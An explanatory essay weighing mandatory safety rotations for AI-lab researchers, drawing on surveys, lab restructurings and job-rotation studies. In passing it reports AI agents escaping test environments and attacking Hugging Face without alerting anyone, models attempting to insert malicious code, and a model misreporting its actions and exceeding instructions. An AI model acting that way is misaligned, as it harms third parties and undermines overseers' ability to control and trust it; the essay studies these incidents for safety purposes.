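# Would Mandatory Safety Rotations for Capabilities Researchers Improve Safety Culture at AI Labs?

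## What the proposal is and what it assumes

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ some researchers to make AI models more capable and others to find and limit the harm those models could do. A mandatory safety rotation would require capabilities researchers to work on safety for a set period and then return to their old jobs. No public account describes such a rule at any lab. The rotation is meant to improve a lab's safety culture, which is roughly the shared values and habits that determine how the lab behaves when safety conflicts with its other goals.

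Under a mandatory rotation, a lab might take a researcher who has spent two years training models to write software and assign her for six months to a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour. She would read long records of what models did while working unsupervised. She would also build tests in which a model could deceive its user or break out of the computer that should contain it, and write up the results for the managers who decide on release. She would then return to her old team. The rotation has worked if she acts differently there, such as by reporting an odd result she would once have ignored, and it has worked better still if her teammates start doing the same.

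Her usual job is capabilities research, which mainly aims to make models able to do more. Safety work aims to find, prevent or limit harm from models. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the technical side of safety work to an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper listed five problems, including unwanted side effects and "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers have since added methods for examining what goes on inside models and for constraining models that might misbehave. Responding to incidents also counts as safety work here.

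The boundary between capabilities and safety work is blurry, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. Still, different people often do the two kinds of work. The skills overlap only partly, and a person training a model succeeds by raising its score, while a person testing it succeeds by finding a new fault. An old argument for keeping builders and checkers apart is that people are poor judges of work they want to see released.

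### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency began using it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. INSAG-4, the group's 1991 report, gave the standard definition: the set of characteristics and attitudes which ensures that, as an overriding priority, safety issues at a nuclear plant receive the attention their significance deserves. A rotation acts directly only on individuals, though the definition also covers organisations.

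Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, divided culture into three layers in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985). The top layer is artefacts, the things a visitor can see, such as a published safety policy. The middle layer is the values people profess. The deepest layer is the assumptions people no longer notice they hold, which at an AI lab would include what everyone expects to happen when a bad test result threatens a launch date. A rotation programme is an artefact, and its supporters are betting that it can change the two layers below.

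Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and easier to measure. It is what staff say, usually in a survey, about how much safety counts in practice at their workplace. Dov Zohar introduced the measure in 1980 with a 40-item questionnaire for workers at 20 Israeli factories. Workers at the same factory largely agreed with one another, and factories with higher scores tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. Workers' perceptions of management's attitude to safety and of safety's relevance to ordinary production mattered most.

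It also helps to distinguish competence, norms and outcomes. Competence is what the researcher can do after six months of testing models. Norms are what her teammates expect of one another, such as whether anyone may delay a training run over a strange result. Outcomes are the harms that occur or are avoided. She might become very good at spotting a model that games its tests, then return to a team where nobody delays anything for that reason. The worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, so a lab would mostly have to judge a rotation by its effects on competence and norms, and then argue that better outcomes follow.

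### Five premises

The case for compulsory rotation needs all of the following to be true, at least in part:

1. Capabilities researchers lack safety knowledge or concern that would change their decisions if they had it.
2. A posting, meaning one period in the safety job, supplies what they lack.
3. The gain lasts after they return, and it reaches colleagues.
4. Compulsion brings in the unwilling without producing box-ticking, where people meet a requirement on paper and change nothing that they do or decide.
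5. Temporary staff do not weaken the safety function, the people and teams whose standing job is safety.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. That is a little too pessimistic, because some failures are only partial. If the researcher's safety training doesn't spread to colleagues, the lab still has one better-trained researcher. If the first premise fails, though, there is nothing for a rotation to fix, and if the fifth fails, the lab could end up less safe than before.

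### What researchers know

The most direct evidence on knowledge is a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which asked 111 AI experts to rate their familiarity with four ideas from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning.

| Idea | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 47% |
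| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

These gaps are less striking when compared with what respondents knew about other machine-learning terms. Everyone knew something about machine-learning algorithms in general, yet 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields. Both are standard textbook topics, so specialists in one area often don't know the terms used in another. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Most of Field's respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed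 that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

The sample is a bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Academics made up 66% of respondents. Only 16%, fewer than twenty people, worked in industry, which here includes any company that does machine learning. The figures describe the wider research community of early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about someone who trains models at OpenAI today.

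It is unclear whether more knowledge would change minds. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the data don't establish this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who worry about AI risk may also read more about it. And the sample included safety researchers, many recruited through a safety fellowship, who were better informed and more concerned than the other respondents, which would produce some correlation by itself.

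Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages and then rated the same statements again. Three of the passages warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to conclude that the reading had an effect. Reading for five minutes is very different from working for six months, so the result doesn't settle whether a posting would be valuable. It does count against the idea that one good explanation would change these researchers' views.

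### How concerned they already are

How concerned AI researchers appear to be about safety depends heavily on the question they are asked. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites an AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70% wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk when asked for the one thing that most worried them. Both results can hold because a person can want much more safety research and still worry most about something nearer, such as misuse or lost jobs. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

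The few sources on researchers inside the leading labs report more concern there than in universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs and four who had left one. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Everyone then at a frontier lab reported regular internal discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics had thought about such systems much less. The interviewers found many of the 182 people they invited through papers on this topic or personal contacts, so the 25 probably overrepresent researchers interested in it.

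In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), about 700 agents followed the one that led the attack, and none alerted a human. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories listed in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, all of whom direct capabilities research.

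In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon was a capabilities researcher, not a safety specialist, and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He told NPR (2026) that his concern came from seeing first-hand how fast the systems were improving. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, said more senior employees are generally more concerned.

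None of this evidence measures how common concern is among rank-and-file capabilities staff. Signatories and people who resign are self-selected, and Marks runs a safety team. Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating danger to raise their valuations, though that does not explain resignations well. The concern is also mostly about future models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, but Common Dreams quoted him as adding that the risk from present models is low.

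Even with those discounts, it is hard to believe that capabilities researchers at the leading labs, as a group, have never thought about safety. If the first premise is that they lack concern, it was probably wrong for many of them by late 2026. But even researchers who worry about superintelligence may lack practical knowledge, such as how to isolate a test machine properly, how a dangerous-capability test can mislead, what the early signs of an escape look like in a log, and whom to tell. Neither Field's questionnaire nor the later interviews tested for this knowledge.

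### Incentives and authority

A rival diagnosis is that people at the labs know enough about safety but cannot act on it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents. In the same weeks, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that each lab has too much to lose by stopping alone. Six months on a testing team would not change that incentive.

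In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from accidents in spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation and finance, and argue that people usually knew of the hazards beforehand. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. Kroll and colleagues see similar conditions in AI companies, where internal targets reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto.

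These cases matter, but they come from a literature about accidents, which overrepresents failed warnings because nobody holds an inquiry when a well-informed engineer quietly postpones a launch.

The two diagnoses also apply to different decisions. Executives decide whether to train the next model, and since several of them already voice alarm, ignorance is a poor explanation for their choices. Researchers make smaller decisions, such as how carefully to set up a test environment, whether to spend an afternoon on a strange transcript, and whether to report it. Practical knowledge could plausibly change those decisions even in a lab that is racing. The OpenAI incidents seem to involve both kinds of failure. Agents got out through at least one previously unknown software flaw, which better-trained staff might or might not have anticipated. Independent researchers also say that the company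 knew of further incidents and kept quiet about them, a problem that training junior staff would not fix.

The first premise is therefore plausible, though untested, if it is limited to practical skill in the decisions that researchers themselves control. The evidence is mostly against it for general concern about AI risk and for the largest decisions a lab makes.

### Two objections to the whole approach

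David Manheim, in the preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), doubts that the methods that sustain safety culture elsewhere will work for AI. Most safety cultures rely on routines, such as checklists and drills, for handling present hazards. People follow them partly because they face the hazard daily or would suffer from a failure themselves. Many AI risks are rare or in the future, and they fall largely on outsiders. A safety culture also usually needs agreement about what the risks are, which AI researchers do not have. Manheim looks instead to methods such as structured risk analysis, audits, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

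Part of this objection is now out of date. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A researcher on rotation can now study real misbehaviour, so Manheim's own point about exposure supports sending her. The objection still holds for the dangers that worry Hubinger most, because nobody can run a realistic drill for a superintelligent system that does not exist. Practice on today's incidents might even give researchers unwarranted confidence about handling such a system.

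Kroll and colleagues raise a different objection, warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system to install, when it grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the organisation has decided in advance to accept a short-term loss. They also cite experiments in which a team member is told to play devil's advocate, which has limited effect when the others see the dissent as a procedural exercise. Colleagues could easily react the same way to a researcher whom the lab has ordered to care about safety for six months.

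That is a serious problem for anyone who expects a rotation to create a safety culture. It is less serious for a modest scheme that trains people, because Kroll and colleagues accept that some team training improves safety substantially, particularly when it helps people overcome barriers of hierarchy and reach a shared understanding of what the system is doing. On their account, a lab would do better to decide which findings will stop a launch before deciding who should rotate.

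Researchers disagree about how far experience from other industries applies to AI. Manheim stresses how AI differs from aviation and nuclear power, while Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that safety has to start from scratch. How far it applies probably depends on the posting. Incident response at an AI lab looks much like incident response at a software company, so evidence from there should transfer fairly well. Research on controlling systems more capable than people has no close counterpart in a hospital or a bank.

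## How AI labs divide safety work now

AI labs already divide safety work in several ways. Some resemble a rotation but differ in who does the work, how long they do it, and who can stop a model.

| Arrangement | Who does the safety work | For how long | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety team | Specialists with their own leader | Indefinitely | Usually executives, on the team's advice |
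| Safety staff under research leaders | Specialists whose boss also runs research | Indefinitely | The research leader, or executives above |
| "Everyone's job" | All engineers, alongside their usual work | No set time | Nobody in particular below the top |
| Fellows and outside assessors | Outsiders | A project or fixed term | The lab, which may ignore them |
| Shared emergency duty | Whoever is on call, including researchers | Until the alert is over | People on call can pause a training run or test |
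| Mandatory rotation | Capabilities researchers | Months, then a return | Depends on the powers of the posting |

OpenAI used four of these arrangements during 2026, so they can coexist, and a lab could add a rotation to most of them. Individual employees also move between safety and other work. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks, became an intern on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI said he would probably stay involved in his old work in some capacity. This ordinary career move took an experienced person out of safety, whereas a rotation would bring capabilities researchers in and then return them to capabilities work with what they had learned.

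### A separate safety team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. Less than a year later, in May 2024, its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Leike's public explanation that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

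Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that can match humans at most tasks, and that about 16 remained. He thought those who left had not coordinated and were "just people sort of individually giving up." His figures are a critic's estimate from outside the company, but nobody disputes that the team ended.

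OpenAI's later safety teams did not last long either. Its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The company disbanded another, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. If a capabilities researcher had started a six-month rotation there in December 2025, the team would have closed before she was halfway through. Temporary staff need experienced people to learn from, so a lab that keeps dissolving its safety teams would struggle to run a rotation.

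One clear advantage of a separate team is that its leader can take a bad test result to the chief executive without first persuading the head of research. But the chief executive can still say no. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model unless its protections bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether the risk is acceptable. Its recommendations are weaker than a veto, and the framework leaves the details of who decides on deployment to another document. Staff turnover has also affected this committee. Sandhini Agarwal, whom Obsolete named as its chair, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

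Anthropic also has a Safeguards Research Team. *One week in AI safety* (2026) reports that the team's head, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril." Axios reported that in the same month Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause development if its models had certain capabilities. The two events may be unrelated. The softened commitment probably affects the power of safety staff more than the resignation does, because a promise to pause commits the company to act on a worrying test result, which even the most respected team leader cannot guarantee.

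### Safety staff under research leaders

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems for two years, left the company. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. According to Gizmodo, Glaese was already head of alignment. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

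Chen gave two reasons. He told employees it was "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development", so that safety staff would take part earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. He also said that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before.

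Safety staff can fix some problems much more easily if they are involved when researchers design the training. Suppose a model learns during training to claim it has run a check that it never ran. If safety staff first see the model two weeks before launch, they can ask for a delay or accept the flaw. If they had been present when researchers chose the training tasks, they might have changed the task that rewarded the false claim.

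A rotation tries to close the same gap by moving capabilities researchers onto the testing team. A merger brings the testers closer to the builders, but a capabilities researcher may still never spend a day on safety work. With rotations, a lab could keep its safety staff under a separate boss and still get some of the contact that Chen wants.

TNW reported that critics of such mergers argue that safety staff who answer to a research leader are less independent than staff with a separate chain of command, and find it harder to delay or stop a launch. After a merger, a safety manager who wants to hold back a model must first persuade a boss who is also responsible for the research that the delay would interrupt. The boss may agree, especially if she comes from alignment research, as Glaese does. But if she doesn't agree, the manager's objection could fail to reach anyone above her.

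#### The dispute over Preparedness

Accounts conflict about a second change at OpenAI that summer. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and quoted OpenAI's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW published the denial.

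In both accounts, senior people inside existing teams take responsibility for separate kinds of risk. The accounts differ over whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro had run Preparedness for around five months, which is shorter than many of the rotations a lab might consider. He stayed at the company and took a narrower job on the implications of self-improving AI.

A reasonable argument for splitting up such a team is that warnings from a central risk group can go unread, while a biologist who works next to the engineers can see how they are changing a model and tell them at once what worries her. The danger is that no one assesses the risks together. A model might look tolerable to the hacking specialist and to the self-improvement specialist, yet alarm someone who considered both abilities. Jain could in principle be that person, since all the specialists report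 to her, but how well this works would depend on how much time she has for it and whether anyone above her listens.

#### Two stops after the merger

OpenAI gave its critics some evidence against their view in early August, when it slowed work on a coming model, Astra, because the model's hacking ability might have reached a level the company calls critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company also paused some training. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

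On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and that Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something of value by not releasing it.

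Safety staff who work under research leaders appear to have some leverage. Within three months of the merger, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and then dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions followed from the kind of testing that safety staff do.

Still, the two decisions are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. Jain publicly explained the September decision, but that does not show she could have imposed it on a research leader who objected. The company was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had just attacked Hugging Face, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it, and it was preparing to go public. A separate safety team might have secured the same decisions in those circumstances, or done so sooner.

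GPT-6.1 Astra was also fairly easy to drop. An assistant that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions annoys paying customers, so the commercial case for releasing it was already weaker. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable. Safety staff inside the research organisation would face a much harder test with a model that customers love, that has no successor close behind, and whose risks fall mainly on people who never use it. If they stopped that model, the critics would have to concede much more.

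### "Everyone's job is safety"

Elon Musk's lab xAI has gone further than merging safety with research. In February 2026, after its safety team had left, Musk said that "everyone's job is safety". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* summarises the rest of Musk's reply as saying that safety teams are powerless and exist mainly to reassure outsiders.

For The Verge's report *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, Hayden Field (2026) spoke to two people who had recently left the company, and their accounts suggest that almost nobody there was responsible for safety. One said that xAI had let its safety team go and kept little review of its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. He called safety "a dead org" and said that staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said that engineers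 put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no person reviewed them first.

Both sources were anonymous and unhappy with the company, so their account may be one-sided. But part of it is easy to check against a new organisation chart that Musk shared, which divided xAI into four areas: its main model, coding, images and video, and software meant to imitate whole companies. Safety was not among them. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, had led both research and safety until that week. OpenAI combined leadership of the two in much the same way five months later, so a shared title by itself is weak evidence of how much safety work a lab does.

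Musk has a point about powerless teams. Leike complained partly that a well-known safety team at OpenAI could not get its way. But abolishing a weak team does not give the remaining engineers its work or any authority. An xAI engineer who finds a serious flaw has her own deadline to meet and can reasonably assume that one of her many colleagues will deal with it. If she does object, it is unclear whom she should tell or who would have to answer.

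Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 that the company fired him after he repeatedly told his supervisors it was neglecting safety in its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety. These are one party's claims, but if they are true, making safety "everyone's job" did not protect an employee who raised concerns about it.

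*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) offers a loose parallel from an experiment with AI agents. The agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had one target for catching cases and another for keeping costs down, and could not meet both. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams where a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those written by a single agent. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to treat a problem as someone else's.

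Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Making one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, though results varied by model. The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a written statement of what the whole system had to achieve.

People may behave differently from these models. Developers trained the models to stay within their instructions, which could explain some of the neglect, and two weaker models showed gaps of only about one and five points. The more useful detail for a lab is that the successful safety lead was itself one of the builders and had a named duty and the authority to act on it. A rotation could give a capabilities researcher both for a few months, but it could just as easily place her on the testing team without any authority.

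### Fellows and embedded assessors

Some labs bring in outsiders for a limited time. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship, inviting external researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the company. Fellows may do much the same work as researchers on rotation, but they have no capabilities team to return to, so what they learn may leave the company with them. A researcher who returns from a rotation can question how a colleague on her capabilities team has set up a training run.

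In November 2026 OpenAI announced a related scheme in which staff from four outside AI safety and research organisations become "embedded assessors", who are meant to give the public a clearer view of how the company evaluates and manages risks. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the scheme fell well short of that promise.

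Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI's employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic has said it will set up a similar programme.

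Assessors have an advantage over a researcher on rotation because OpenAI does not decide whether to promote them. But the limits on conversation matter a great deal if the aim is to change a lab's culture, since newcomers learn much about a workplace from lunch conversations, stray complaints and messages nobody meant as evidence. A capabilities researcher on a safety posting would already have access to most of that. She would know which test everyone privately distrusts, and her old teammates could tell her about a problem without asking the company first. Assessors are better placed to report such a problem to the public, but they may not hear of it.

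Neither scheme, as described, lets outsiders stop a model. They can publish or complain, and the company decides how to respond.

### Shared emergency duty

The closest thing to compulsory safety duty for researchers is an alert rule that OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company pages its safety, security and research teams together when its monitoring identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

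OpenAI also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If both steps take their full time, about an hour could pass between detection and a pause. The rule applies when the company's more capable models use software tools during tests or reinforcement learning.

Suppose a researcher on call is paged at two in the morning because a model in training may have reached a computer outside the environment that should contain it, but the records are ambiguous. She and her colleagues should stop the run unless they can show by half past two that the alarm is false. They don't have to prove that anything dangerous has happened, and they should stop even if this wastes expensive computing time and irritates the people whose experiment it is. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no such rule to support them.

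This rule gives the people on call more direct authority than the other arrangements give ordinary staff, but only to pause a run or a test. It does not let them cancel a model or block its release, and their managers can presumably restart the work once the alarm is over.

OpenAI's announcement also omits many details that would determine how the rule works in practice, including which researchers are on call, whether they take turns, how the company trains them, and what happens if the research team calls the alarm false and the security team disagrees. If the researchers who answer are running the experiment, they have an obvious reason to want it to continue. Paging three teams at once should help, provided any one of them can insist on a pause.

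The duty falls well short of a rotation because the researcher never leaves her usual job. She might deal with an alert for an hour and be back at her own experiment by morning. She would not spend weeks designing a test, reading records of a model's behaviour or arguing with a product manager about the results. Google's voluntary postings are closer to a rotation because they temporarily move software developers into the teams that keep its services running.

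How much a researcher learns from being on call depends partly on how often serious alerts occur. If they are rare, she may go months without handling one and have little practice when the first arrives. Frequent serious alerts would give her plenty of practice, but they would also be a more urgent problem for the lab than her training.

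## Whether a short posting builds safety skill

A researcher on call learns from whatever goes wrong during her shift. A posting of several months would give her far more practice, but how much skill she would gain depends on what counts as skill. After a week with a testing team, she would know what its members do and whom to ask about a strange log. After a few months, she might build a useful test, provided an experienced colleague chose the question and checked the result. Working alone is harder because she would have to decide what to test, notice when a reassuring result is wrong, and defend an unwelcome finding to a manager who wants to launch.

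A lab does not need every researcher to be able to do safety work alone. If the posting is meant to change how a researcher works after she returns to her old team, familiarity with safety work and some supervised practice may be enough. If the lab counts her as one of its safety staff during the posting, she must either be able to work alone or have a supervisor with time to spare. Nearly all the published evidence concerns familiarity and supervised work.

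### What studies of job rotation found

More than half of US organisations said in a 2014–15 survey that they rotated staff. *More Hype Than Substance?* (Mlekus and Maier, 2021) combined 56 studies of job rotation, covering 284,086 people.

Those studies use "rotation" for two different things. In job rotation, someone moves to another function or department without a change in pay or rank. In task rotation, people switch between tasks within the same job, as when assembly-line workers trade stations. A safety rotation is a job rotation, while sharing an emergency pager is closer to task rotation. Mlekus and Maier pooled the two for their main estimates, some of which appear here.

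| Outcome | Correlation with rotation | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour flexibility (how easily an employer can move staff between jobs) | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.55 | 3 |
| Career success | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.51 | 3 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 | 8 |
| Individual performance | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 | 10 |
| Competence development | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.30 | 4 |
| Innovativeness | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.30 | 5 |

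A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they have a perfect one. At 0.13, rotation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in performance. Suppose half of a lab's researchers have rotated and performance follows a bell curve. A randomly chosen researcher who rotated would outperform a randomly chosen one who had not about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. At 0.32, the figure would be about 68%.

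Competence development is the outcome that matters most for a safety rotation, but the evidence on it is thin. The estimate is also 0.13, but it comes from only four studies and the interval includes zero, so we can't tell whether rotation builds competence. For learning and development as a whole, which also includes career success and flexibility, the estimate was higher for job rotation (0.21) than for task rotation (0.09), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

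More worryingly, studies in the same category that measured the outcome some time after the rotation found a much weaker relationship than studies that measured the rotation and the outcome at the same time, with a gap of 0.43. With so few studies, the gap may reflect differences between workplaces, but a real gain in skill should still be there after a delay.

The results also depended heavily on how researchers measured success. For organisational performance, the correlation was 0.18 when somebody judged the result and 0.01 when it came from objective data such as company records. A likely reason is that the same person often reports both the rotation and its benefits. A manager who set up the scheme would like it to have worked, and an employee who enjoys the variety may rate everything about her job more highly. None of these studies measured learning and development objectively, for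 example by testing what people had learned. If an AI lab only asked returning researchers whether the posting had helped, they would probably say it had.

It is also hard to tell whether rotation caused these outcomes, because 46 of the 56 studies only recorded who rotated and how they were doing. Companies may rotate the people they already plan to promote, which would produce a correlation with career success even if the rotation taught them nothing. Well-run companies may be more likely both to rotate staff and to perform well. The result for flexibility is close to true by definition, since someone who has held two jobs can usually fill either. Mlekus and Maier found no significant difference between the correlational studies and the ten with an experimental or partly experimental design, but a comparison with only ten studies, spread over so many outcomes, could miss a large difference.

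The total sample is less informative than its size suggests because four studies account for about 87% of the participants, although removing them barely changed the estimates. The job satisfaction figure may not apply to a safety posting, because it pools job rotation and task rotation. Job rotation alone had a correlation of about zero with employee attitudes, which include satisfaction, while task rotation had a correlation of 0.10. When both kinds are pooled, rotation is often associated with flexible staff, but researchers have hardly tested whether it builds competence. Experiments that randomly assign people to training are more informative, though they last hours instead of months.

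### Being told about a job, watching it and doing it

Cross-training means teaching members of a team their teammates' tasks. Much of the early research was done for the US Navy, whose crews have to act together quickly. In the lightest version, positional clarification, trainees get a description of a teammate's job. In positional modelling, they watch the teammate work. In positional rotation, they do the job themselves, which is closest to a safety posting.

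Volpe and colleagues reported in 1996 that cross-training improved teamwork. To replicate and extend that result, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues had 40 three-person teams perform a simulated radar task (*The impact of cross-training on team functioning*, 1998). Teams whose members had practised one another's jobs knew more about those jobs, and the researchers suggest that this knowledge lets a team coordinate without having to talk. Positional rotation worked for tasks in which each person depended heavily on the others, and the training mattered only when the workload was high.

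That limit makes sense for an AI lab too. In a quiet week, a capabilities researcher can ask the testing team what it needs from her. Two days before a launch, nobody may have time to explain that her late change to a model has made two weeks of test results useless, so she would have to know it already.

Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, ran two computer-simulation experiments, with 45 and 49 teams. In both, cross-training gave team members a more similar understanding of how their jobs fitted together. Teams with a more similar understanding tended to coordinate better, and those that coordinated better tended to perform better. The two experiments gave different results on how deep the training had to go, so they don't settle whether doing a job is worth the extra time compared with hearing about it or watching it.

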